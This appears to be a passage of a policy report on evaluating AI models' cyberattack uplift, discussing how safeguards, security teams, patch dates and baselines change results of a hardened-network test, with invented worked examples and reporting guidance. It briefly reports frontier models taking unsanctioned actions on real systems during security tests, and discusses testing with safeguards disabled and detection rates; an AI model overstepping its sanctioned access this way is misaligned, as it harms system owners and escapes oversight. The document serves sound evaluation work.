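After the Zero Energy test, the NCSC said it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into a proportion of British company networks, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). It was thinking particularly of those that do not meet Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme for basic protections, or the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. The NCSC also cautioned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

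This defender world suits decisions about minimum security standards and about where a government should send help first. It can mislead people about how much AI has changed the risk. Suppose a novice without AI gets into the clinic 50% of the time, and AI raises this to 60%. Most of that 60% is due to the clinic's poor security.

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, similarly attributes the danger to weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for too long, not to new methods of attack (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But he also worries that attackers can now find those weaknesses on a huge scale, which a ten-point gain per clinic would not capture.

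### Defences as they are today

Anyone estimating the harm a model could do in the next few months needs to know what typical defences are like, but the evidence is incomplete. According to Martin's description of the NCSC's annual report, even state-linked hackers often got in through known flaws in internet-facing software because victims had not installed available patches in time. Zero Energy's systems, which were about ten weeks out of date, may therefore have been more typical than they look.

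Some evidence also comes from accidents. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. In most cases they used basic means, such as exposed login details, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). In AISI's incident, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unsanctioned actions. *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* (Out-Law News) reports that AISI knew of no real-world harm from them.

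These were real systems, with whatever mistakes their owners had made, so in that respect they are more realistic than any range. We cannot calculate a success rate from them, because we do not know how many other systems the models tried and failed to enter. A range whose designers have removed every exposed password lacks the kind of route that most of these models took, so it may be harder to enter than a real company with equally good security on paper.

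Attackers do not yet seem to have taken full advantage. Martin reported that by late September software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November the NCSC warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents over the coming months, but experts still saw no matching increase in the exploitation of flaws.

Typical defences may be holding, but other factors could also explain the lack of a visible rise in attacks. Attackers may have been slow to adopt AI, developers' safeguards may have turned them away, or victims may not have noticed the intrusions. The lack of a visible rise is also weak evidence about the two models that solved Zero Energy, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only on 3 September and GPT-6.2 Astra after both reports. It is better evidence about the spring's models, which could already attack undefended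 networks but had not set off a visible wave of attacks six months later.

An estimate based on today's defences also goes out of date. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC now thinks any organisation's cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably outdated. A single "typical" defence hides the difference between the clinic and the bank, and the invented target mix below shows that this difference can change the answer completely.

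### Best practice

Companies that set thresholds against hardened targets mainly worry about very large harms. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If a break-in at a small firm costs $1 million (an invented figure), it would take 200,000 of them to reach $200 billion. An attack on a power grid or a large bank could do as much damage with far fewer break-ins, and these organisations usually have better defences.

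An AI model's success against a hardened product matters to everyone who uses that product. In OpenAI's tests, Astra built an attack that ran commands on the host computer as soon as a hardened browser opened a file. A clinic and a bank may both use that browser, and neither can patch a flaw that nobody has discovered. Both are exposed to the initial attack, though the bank is more likely to notice what the attacker does next.

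Assuming that defenders follow best practice therefore suits the decision about whether a model needs exceptional protection. An evaluator who relies on that assumption alone can miss a lot of harm, because a model that cannot break into a bank may still be able to steal from thousands of small firms. OpenAI's second-highest level, "High", partly covers such harm. A model qualifies if it automates attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or if it automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice, regardless of the target's other protections.

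### Marginal risk

Knowing the defences still leaves open how much of the danger comes from the model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to estimate marginal risk for models whose weights are public. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), a report on a meeting at Columbia University, summarises the six steps:

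1. Specify the threat, including who would attack what, and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Examine the defences that exist without them.
4. Present evidence of the risk that releasing the weights would add.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

In phishing, for example, the existing risk is the money that criminals already steal with emails they write themselves, and the existing defences include spam filters and bank checks. The added risk is the extra money they would steal with an open model's help. The fifth step is to ask whether filters and banks could adapt cheaply. If they could, the added risk may not last long.

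Kapoor and colleagues found that research at the time could not establish the marginal risk of open models in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that people who disagreed about misuse had often studied different steps under different assumptions. The first finding predates all the cyber range results discussed earlier, but the second still describes disputes like the one over whether current models can defeat "hardened" targets.

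The marginal risk of releasing an open model depends on what the evaluator compares it with. In an earlier policy brief, Bommasani, Kapoor and their co-authors suggested two baselines, closed models and pre-existing technologies. An open model mainly adds freedom from safeguards when compared with an equally capable closed model, but it adds everything the AI can do when compared with a search engine. The same release could therefore have a small marginal risk relative to the closed model and a large one relative to the search engine.

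### A fixed year or a moving baseline?

OpenAI compares some of its models with tools from a fixed past year. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI closely tracks a type of harm only if it is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way without frontier AI, using existing tools (for example, those available as of 2021). For biology, a model reaches the High level if it gives a novice meaningful help beyond what they could get from unlimited access to 2021 tools.

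The cyber thresholds depend on how hardened the target is and are not tied to a fixed year. The standard can therefore change even if the wording of the rule does not, because the protections that make a target hardened today may be ordinary in three years.

OpenAI is revising the framework but does not appear to have published a replacement, so the 2021 baseline seems to remain in place. That baseline fixes the attacker's tools but not the defences. If DNA companies start screening every order, the danger falls, but a model still helps a novice just as much relative to 2021 tools.

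A baseline that moves with each release has a different weakness. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by three percentage points, and a developer adds protection only when the increase is at least five.

| | Attacker's success | Increase since the previous release | Increase since the fixed year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed year | 10% | – | – |
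| First release | 13% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Second release | 16% | 3 points | 6 points |
| Third release | 19% | 3 points | 9 points |
| Fourth release | 22% | 3 points | 12 points |

If an evaluator compares each release with its predecessor, none reaches the five-point limit, even though the attacker's chance of success has more than doubled. The second release does reach the limit when the evaluator compares it with the fixed year.

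Supporters of the moving baseline can reply that a release decision should depend on what it would change. If the first three models remain available, withholding the fourth prevents an increase of three points, not 12. A fixed baseline also eventually stops being informative, because every later model would exceed the limit, including a weak one that added nothing to what attackers already had.

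The reply holds for a single developer that cannot influence others, but less well when several developers use it. If two companies release equally capable models in the same week, each can point to the other and conclude that its own release adds nothing, although together they have raised the risk. A government could restrain both. Some of the baseline is also reversible, because a company can withdraw a closed model or strengthen its safeguards, though nobody can recall published weights.

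OpenAI's framework uses both approaches. The company uses the fixed year to help decide when a biology model is dangerous. When it judges whether its safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk from other developers' models and what is publicly known about their safeguards. This division is sensible if the company publishes both comparisons, because a reader who sees only the three-point increase cannot discover the 12-point one.

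### How the mix of targets changes the answer

In a hypothetical example, an AI succeeds against 60% of weak targets, 20% of ordinary ones and 2% of hardened ones. Most of the potential harm (the damage if every target were compromised) comes from a few hardened targets.

| Type of target | AI's success rate | Share of all targets | Share of potential harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60% | 70% | 5% |
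| Ordinary | 20% | 25% | 15% |
| Hardened | 2% | 5% | 80% |

Weighting the success rates by the number of targets gives 0.70 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% + 0.05 × 2%, or about 47%. Weighting them by potential harm gives 0.05 × 60% + 0.15 × 20% + 0.80 × 2%, or 7.6%. If the AI attacked every target once, it would break into nearly half of them but cause less than 8% of the possible damage. An evaluator could accurately report either figure as the main result.

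The two averages also change by different amounts when the AI improves. If its success rate against hardened targets rose from 2% to 12%, the average by number of targets would rise from 47.1% to 47.6%, which few readers would notice. The average by harm would roughly double, from 7.6% to 15.6%. A developer worried about catastrophes should therefore watch the average by harm or, better still, the success rate against hardened targets alone.

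Neither average accounts for attackers who choose their targets. An attacker who wants an easy success will pick weak targets and succeed 60% of the time. One who wants to do the most damage might pick other targets. If there are 100 targets and 100 units of potential harm, each weak target accounts for about 0.07 units, each ordinary one for 0.6 and each hardened one for 16. Multiplying each figure by the success rate for that type of target gives the average damage per attempt.

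| Type of target | Potential harm per target | Average damage per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Ordinary | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Hardened | 16 | 0.32 |

Although 98% of attempts on a hardened target fail, the average attempt does more than seven times as much damage as one on a weak target. This makes the hardened target the better choice only if failure has no consequences for the attacker. Someone who risks arrest, or needs a steady income, would probably still prefer the weakly defended clinic. The criminal in Amazon's account made a similar choice and gave up on well-defended organisations.

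It would be difficult to fill in the first table with real results, because evaluators seldom report them by how well the target is defended. FrontierCyber, a set of tests on real software and hardware, sorts its challenges by difficulty instead. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium, 39% of the hard and none of the "elite" ones. Because the model did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, the labels do not reliably indicate how well a target would resist it. They also cannot represent weak, ordinary and hardened organisations, since a difficult flaw may be in a network that nobody monitors.

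### Should promised defences count?

The fifth defender world assumes that defenders will use AI as well as attackers do. Britain is trying to bring this about. Its planned "Cyber Shield" would use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and essential services, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. The government has since set aside £60 million for a first phase focused on detecting and blocking attacks.

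Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. As Martin explains it, an attacker gets a clear signal of success when the attack code works or the malware reports back, and automated tools do well with such signals. Defenders often get no such signal. A failed attack also usually does the attacker little harm, whereas a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the system it was meant to protect, so a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

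The experiments with live defenders support Chismon, because some AI defenders stopped the attacker only by cutting off the whole network. Chismon suggests starting with low-risk work, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts, and judging other uses partly by how predictable and reversible they are.

The NCSC is more optimistic in its annual report. It expects the "structural advantage" to stay with defenders, because they own the network and can monitor it, change it and decide what counts as acceptable behaviour, but it says this depends on investment and disciplined use. The two positions are compatible if Chismon describes what defenders can safely automate now and the report describes what they could achieve later. An evaluator who assumes the fifth world treats the later situation as if it already existed.

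Early results show why there may be a long delay between finding security flaws and fixing them. A British government project called DROMOS used frontier AI to find hundreds of potential security issues in government systems, some of them critical. But a separate government pilot concluded that "finding isn't the same as fixing", because each discovery has to go through the same review and patching process as any other, according to *When AI leaves the lab*. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports the NCSC's warning that looking for flaws with AI could make an organisation less secure if it has no process for dealing with them.

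Access to AI tools is another obstacle for defenders. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that organisations will need AI tools to meet the new baseline for security, and that most will have to get them from the leading AI companies. If those companies restrict their strongest cyber models, as OpenAI did with Astra, some defenders will have to use weaker ones.

There is a serious case for taking future defences into account. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote that the most neglected defence against AI risks is societal resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. If evaluations never counted better patching or DNA screening as reducing risk, developers and governments would have less reason to pay for them, and the only way to lower a measured risk would be to restrict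 the model. An evaluator who ignores the prospect of better defences might also recommend a permanent restriction when a temporary one would be enough.

However, this is a reason to build defences, not to credit them before they exist. Calling a defence neglected implies that much of it is still missing. If evaluators credit it anyway, the model looks safer and the pressure to build it disappears.

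Suppose, for illustration, that attackers make 1,000 attempts a month and succeed in 20% of them, and that a promised defence would lower this to 8%. If an evaluator reports 8% before the defence is in place, every month of delay brings 120 more successful attacks than the evaluation predicted, or 1,440 over a year. Underrating a defence also does harm, since a developer might withhold a useful model for longer than necessary. The developer can correct that mistake by releasing the model later, but it cannot take back open weights that it released because it overrated a defence.

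A reasonable compromise is to credit a defence once it is working, at its measured strength, and to show promised defences as a separate scenario with a date. Under this rule, the experts' forecast of biological risk with mandatory DNA screening would be a scenario, not the main estimate.

Developers can also help put promised defences in place before they release a model. In one test, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers. If the maintainers publish a patch before the model's release, an evaluator can count it as a defence for the organisations that install it. Giving defenders early access to a model also lets them fix flaws before its release, but the evaluator should measure how many flaws they have fixed, not how many organisations have access.

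### Matching the defender world to the decision

| Decision | Defender world | Baseline | Promised defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release a model | Today's defences, with separate results for weak, ordinary and hardened targets | Tools available now and tools from a fixed year | Leave out |
| Invest in security | The organisation's own defences, as last tested | The same defences without the new spending | Compare results with and without them |
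| Write a law | A published standard with a date, plus the weakest targets that matter | A fixed year, with scheduled reviews | Count only when legally in force |

For a release decision, evaluators should mainly assume the defences that exist on the day of release, because those are the ones the model will face. They can first run a simple test with no defences, and a model that clearly fails it may need no further testing in that field until it improves. If a model succeeds against best-practice targets, the developer no longer needs a precise mix of targets. The strongest outside defences have failed, so the decision depends on whether the model's safeguards are good enough. OpenAI was in this position with Astra.

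For a model between these extremes, the developer should weight the results by potential harm if worried about catastrophe, and by number of targets if worried about widespread crime. A developer that plans to publish the model's weights should also expect attackers to improve the model later, while old and unpatched systems remain in use.

**Security investment.** A hospital that can test itself has little use for an average over other organisations. In *Frontier AI*, New Zealand's NCSC tells organisations to assume that attackers will get in, because AI leaves organisations less time to install patches. A hospital following this advice would start its test with the attacker already inside and measure how long its staff take to respond. It should also assume an attacker whose AI model has no safeguards, since the British NCSC expects that during 2027 open models will reach abilities comparable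 to those seen on Zero Energy.

Detection helps only if it leads to action in time. After the summer's incidents, Ollie Whitehouse, the British NCSC's chief technology officer, said that detection after the fact would not be enough (UKTN, *NCSC concerned over unsanctioned actions of frontier AI models*, 2026). The hospital should therefore test both its alarms and its ability to isolate and restore systems.

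A government dividing a national budget among targets should not automatically spend most of it on the hardened ones. In the invented mix, halving the AI's success rate against weak targets, from 60% to 30%, would lower the harm-weighted average by 1.5 points. Halving it against hardened targets, from 2% to 1%, would lower the average by only 0.8 points and spare far fewer victims. The best choice depends on what each improvement costs.

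**Law.** A legal threshold applies to many companies over many years, so it needs a defender world that any tester can reproduce. "Hardened" is too vague for that, but two laboratories could each build "a network that meets the 2026 edition of a named standard". Companies' own frameworks already play a legal role. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to satisfy California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. Without a common definition, each company can show compliance using its own definition of a well-defended target.

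Unlike developers, lawmakers can also require more of the weakest organisations that matter. They might set a minimum standard for hospitals and a separate duty for AI companies, and test each against the same defender world. A fixed baseline year would keep gradual growth from falling outside the law, and a scheduled review would keep the baseline relevant. If better defences justify a looser rule, the law can make the change conditional on those defences. For example, a restriction on biology models could end once every DNA supplier has to screen its orders and inspectors have confirmed that the screening works.

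## How should a result be reported so that its conditions travel with it?

Choosing sensible defensive conditions achieves little if readers never learn what they were. In the first week of December 2026, news coverage of Zero Energy omitted many of the conditions that AISI had included in its announcement.

AISI named the models and the range in its title, but none of the conditions. In the second paragraph, AISI says it disabled the models' cyber safeguards. It sums up the finding by saying the models "could successfully compromise a more secure network without human help". The stronger network and the lack of help both make the models look more capable. A reporter who quoted only that sentence would omit that the safeguards were disabled and that the network had no security team.

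At least nine outlets covered the result within four days, and none of their headlines included either of those two conditions. Four reports had "five hours" in the headline, including Shanklin (2026), *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Five hours was the time of the fastest of 12 runs, about a third of the median.

A condition left out of a headline can go in the line under it. Constantin's article used that line to say that the safeguards were off. In Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the line adds only that the model took just over five hours and had no human assistance. In Kovacs's *UK’s Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn’t Survive Its First Round* (2026), it names the models and the range but gives no conditions.

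Readers who read further into the articles learned more about the test conditions. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) mentions the missing security team in its fifth paragraph and the safeguards in its sixth. The articles by Zorz, Thesis9, 陈 (*OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题*, 2026) and Faisal (*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, 2026) mention both conditions and the head start from the misconfigured router. Of these five articles, only Zorz's mentions that AISI had switched off a Windows password protection and that the systems lacked recent updates.

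Some reports also introduced errors. Faisal lists the caveats correctly but ends by calling Zero Energy "a small, undefended network", although it had many defences and lacked only people to respond. The EconoTimes headline reports 12 attempts at one test as 12 tests. 陈 compares the five months experts spent building the test with the five hours the AI took to pass it, a mismatch that Thesis9 points out in similar coverage.

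Testers can't control headlines, but they can put the main conditions in the sentence people are most likely to copy. For Zero Energy, that sentence could have been "With its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened test network that nobody was watching."

### What to put in the report

| What to report | Example of enough detail | What can go wrong if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The state of each safeguard | Refusals removed, filters off, account monitoring on | Readers treat a stolen model's abilities as those of the public service, which overstates the risk from ordinary customers |
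| Outside defences that were present, weakened or absent | Protective software on, password protection off for technical reasons, no security team | Readers apply the result to a well-watched network, which overstates the danger there |
| The attacker's starting access, budget and knowledge | Connected to the network, no login details, 100 million tokens, no internet | An unreported foothold overstates the danger from outsiders, and an unreported small budget understates the danger from patient attackers |
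| What counted as success, and whether detection counted as failure | Recovered one administrator's password, and alerts had no consequences | Readers assume the attacker also stayed hidden or stole data, which overstates the result |
| The date of the patches, flaws or rules | No security updates from September 2026 or later | Old patches overstate the danger to a target that updates promptly |
| The number of attempts, and whether the tester reset the target | 12 attempts, 12 successes, network rebuilt each time | A lucky success looks like a reliable one |

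Saying that a safeguard was "on" is often too vague. OpenAI reports the share of jailbreak requests that Astra refuses, and it applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. A tester should therefore report both the refusal rate and the type of account used.

A report should give the date of the flaws tested, which can matter as much as any single defence. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra gives the 100% score on ExploitBench in a sentence that mentions neither the date of the flaws nor the less restricted Daybreak Blue access. *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post by noze, reports a score of 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The model may have learned about the older flaws in training, or the newer ones may be harder. Either way, reporting "100%" without a date would mislead readers about how the model handles new flaws.

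### Change one defence at a time

Readers can't tell from a list of conditions how much each one affected the result. To measure that, a tester needs a *paired design*, which means running the same model on the same task with and without one defence. The tester keeps everything else the same and resets the target after every attempt.

Each version of the task also needs a control group of attackers without the AI. Comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which EconoTimes calls "the control model", shows only how much better the newer model is, not what an attacker could do without either.

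The control group has to face the same defences as the group with the AI. In the earlier invented example, adding defenders lowers the success rate without the AI from 10% to 3.5%. Attackers with the noisy AI succeed 7.3% of the time against the same defenders. A tester who reused the undefended control would calculate an uplift of 7.3 − 10 = −2.7 percentage points and conclude that the AI hinders attackers. The correct figure is 7.3 − 3.5 = +3.8 points.

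Measuring the defended uplift takes far more attempts, because both success rates are low. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 10% and 60%, a tester needs fewer than 20 attempts per group. Detecting the difference between 3.5% and 7.3% with the same probability takes about 550 per group. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 550 runs would cost about $92,000. The control group would also need 550 attempts by people, while RAND's whole trial had 157 participants.

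Testers need fewer attacks if they record more than success or failure. Suppose the tester switches the monitoring on but asks the security team not to intervene, so that every attack runs to its end. Twenty attacks with 20 noisy actions each give 400 chances to see whether the monitoring raises an alert. If the true detection rate is 10%, the estimate would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, or more if alerts come in clusters. The logs also show how long before the end of each attack the first alert came, which is the time a security team would have had to respond. A few attempts with a live team are still necessary, because attackers and defenders both change their behaviour once someone responds.

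Adding one defence at a time to an unprotected network can give the wrong answer. In the experiment with ten identical web servers, securing one of them barely slowed the attacker, so a tester who secured each server on its own would have concluded that securing them was pointless. The tester should therefore also start with every defence on and remove one at a time. With five defences, this takes 12 conditions: one with no defences, one with all five, five with only one defence on and five with only one off. Testing every combination would take 32. At 12 attempts per condition and $168 per attempt, model usage would cost about $24,000 instead of $65,000, excluding any controls.

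### When the full grid costs too much

Testing all nine cells in the grid of safeguards and outside defences takes nine groups with the AI and three control groups without it. People working without the AI never encounter its safeguards, so one control group can serve a whole row. Testing only the four corners takes four groups with the AI and two without, which halves the total from twelve to six.

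The tester first runs the model with both safeguards and outside defences off. If the model succeeds, the tester keeps safeguards off and runs it again with outside defences fully present. If the two results are similar, a test with outside defences partly present is unlikely to give a very different result. If they differ, the tester should spend the remaining money on testing the defence most likely to explain the difference.

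That defence should be one that only some real targets have and that could change the verdict if switched on or off. On a network like Zero Energy, the obvious candidate is a security team that responds to alerts. In a phishing study, it might be the spam filter, which several of the experiments bypassed.

### A specimen report

The following one-page report and all its numbers are invented. It uses the formula P = c × (1 − d)ⁿ to compare a novice working alone (c = 0.10, n = 10) with one who has an AI (c = 0.60, n = 20, or n = 5 if the AI works quietly).

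| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | How much does the AI help a lone novice take over a small company's network? |
| Rule set before the test | The danger is serious if the AI adds at least 20 percentage points to the chance of success |
| Safeguards | Off in three conditions. On in two, where the novice gets the AI's help in one attack out of five |
| Outside defences | Protective software on all machines. Security team absent in two conditions and present in three |
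| Attacker | Connected to the network without login details, with eight hours per attempt |
| Success | Control of the main administrator account before anyone detects the attack |
| Date | All security updates up to 1 November 2026 |
| Likely bias | Overstates the danger from outsiders, who must first get in. Understates the danger from experts |

| Condition | Without AI | With AI | Added by the AI |
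|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off, no security team | 10% | 60% | +50 points |
| Safeguards off, team catches 10% of noisy actions | 3.5% | 7.3% | +3.8 points |
| Same, but the AI works quietly | 3.5% | 35% | +32 points |
| Safeguards on, no security team | 10% | 20% | +10 points |
| Safeguards on, team catches 10% of noisy actions | 3.5% | 4.2% | +0.8 points |

The table covers only two detection rates, so the report should also give the detection rate at which the verdict changes. With safeguards off, the noisy AI adds 0.60 × (1 − d)²⁰ − 0.10 × (1 − d)¹⁰ to the chance of success. This equals 0.20 when (1 − d)¹⁰ is two-thirds, which makes *d* about 4%. For the quiet AI, the same calculation gives about 19%.

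The report would end with a *conditional verdict*, a conclusion that names the defensive conditions under which it holds:

> With its safeguards off, this AI is a serious danger to the tested network if the security team catches fewer than about 4% of noisy actions, or fewer than about 19% if the attacker makes the AI work quietly. With its public safeguards on, it adds at most 10 percentage points to a novice's chance of success, which is below the level set for a serious danger.

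A company can compare these figures with its own detection rate. If its security team caught 20 of 50 noisy actions in an exercise, that rate would be about 40%, well above both limits even allowing for chance.

A badly worded report of the same test might say that the AI "makes attackers six times as likely to succeed". This is true of the first row, but it omits the safeguards, the missing security team and the 10% baseline. Reporting that "in realistic conditions, the AI adds less than one percentage point" would be just as misleading, because that result, from the last row, doesn't show what happens if the safeguards fail or the attacker asks for stealth.

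A real report would also need margins of error. If the 60% came from 12 successes in 20 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Even if the rate without AI were known exactly, the limit for the noisy AI, estimated at 4%, could then be anywhere from about 1% to 6%.

Irregular warned that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real-world systems, but said the successes it had seen did not include "fully hardened" targets. This is close to a conditional verdict. If Irregular had also defined "fully hardened" and described the state of the safeguards, a company could work out which part of the verdict applies to it.

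### What existing guidance asks for

The Frontier Model Forum tells companies to state the main assumptions behind their threat models. Its list covers the tools, skills and resources an attack requires, the attacker's level of ability and intentions, and which vulnerabilities are in scope. The Forum also wants each threat scenario to describe the attacker, the vulnerabilities, the techniques, the stages of the attack and its estimated impact. Neither list includes the target's defences, so a company could follow both without reporting whether anyone was monitoring the network.

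The thresholds the Forum quoted in February 2026 are uneven in the same way. Amazon's concerns how much a model would help a moderately skilled person find and exploit new flaws, and unlike Meta's first cyber threshold, it does not describe the target. Anthropic's included "hard-to-detect" intrusions among its examples, but a test in which alerts have no consequences can't measure how hard an intrusion is to detect.

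Aguirre and colleagues recommend that researchers standardise uplift benchmarks for cyberattacks and build tools to collect and analyse the data. They want measurement to focus on bottlenecks, where a little help could quickly lead to more successful attacks, and they want regulators to make developers report uplift. None of these recommendations specifies which defences a standard benchmark should include. If everyone adopted a benchmark with passive targets, results would be easier to compare but would all leave out detection. The follow-up study at RAND called for active defenders, so a future standard benchmark could include them.

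In 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed STREAM, a reporting standard for chemistry and biology evaluations. Developers who follow it identify the version of the model they tested, the safety measures that were active and the human performance they compared it with. These details would have cleared up much of the uncertainty about safeguards in the two biology studies. But STREAM was designed first for benchmarks, which don't involve ordering DNA, and it has no separate heading for outside defences. Adding a line for DNA screening, even one marked "not tested", would remind readers that this obstacle exists.

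### Could a developer just pick the reassuring row?

When a report covers five conditions, a developer can choose which of the five results to quote. In the specimen, the AI adds between 0.8 and 50 percentage points depending on the condition, and a press release could truthfully quote the smaller figure. An agency that wants a bigger security budget may be tempted to quote the larger one.

Chance makes the problem worse when each condition has few attempts. Suppose the defences made no difference and every attempt had a 50% chance of success. With 12 conditions and five attempts in each, there would be a 32% chance that at least one condition showed no successes. Someone could then present that condition as proof that a defence works.

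Before anyone sees a result, evaluators should state which defensive condition will decide the conclusion, how many attempts they will allow, and what level will count as serious. The report should still include the other conditions, but they can't replace the one chosen in advance.

Some company rules already do part of this. OpenAI's Critical threshold names hardened targets in advance, but leaves open which targets qualify and how often the model has to succeed. Several companies' thresholds refer to "significant" or "meaningful" uplift, which, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, leaves developers to judge how much is acceptable. A more complete rule might be "at least three successes in 12 attempts on this named network, with updates less than 30 days old and a security team that can disconnect machines". (These numbers are also invented.)

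A developer could still choose an easy condition in advance. The deciding condition should therefore be based on the decision the test is meant to inform, and an outside party, such as AISI, should agree to it. Publishing the condition before the test would let critics object before they know whom the choice favours.

The conditions of a test can also differ from those planned. On Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let the models skip the break-in. If the conclusion had depended on whether they could break in from outside, the 12 successes could not have settled it. The right response is to report both the planned and actual conditions, as AISI did, and run the planned test again.

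### When to test again

A conditional verdict stops applying when its conditions change. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to update their threat models in response to new threat intelligence, security research, test results and incident reports. Few companies could repeat a full evaluation after every such change, but they can check whether the change might alter the verdict. In the specimen, with safeguards off and a noisy AI, raising the detection rate from 2% to 6% would change the verdict, but raising it from 6% to 10% would not.

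| Change in defences | What to do |
|---|---|
| Someone finds a new way around the refusals or filters | Repeat the safeguards-on attempts with the new method |
| The developer gives more people a less restricted version | Test that version as the ordinary product |
| Someone steals or publishes the weights, or a free model catches up | Base decisions on the safeguards-off result |
| Targets install a fix for a flaw the model used | Repeat the attack on the patched target |
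| Defenders adopt new detection rules | Run the rules over the old logs, then make a few live attempts |
| A screening law comes into force | Replace the forecast with measured detection rates |
| A real attack gets past a defence that held in the test | Compare the real defence with the tested one and repeat the test |

The advice that followed the Zero Energy result could lead to a retest. 陈 reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to fix flaws within hours of discovering them, disconnect systems that don't need the internet and retire old systems they can no longer maintain. If many companies did so, a network whose updates are ten weeks old would poorly represent a typical target, and the result would overstate the danger. Evidence that companies have made these changes should trigger the retest, not the advice alone.

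Some changes go unnoticed, such as the theft of a model or the slow decay of an unmaintained network, so a report should have an expiry date as well as a list of triggers. For tests of attack code, three months would be a reasonable starting point, because ExploitBench produced a very different score when it was rebuilt with flaws from a period of that length.
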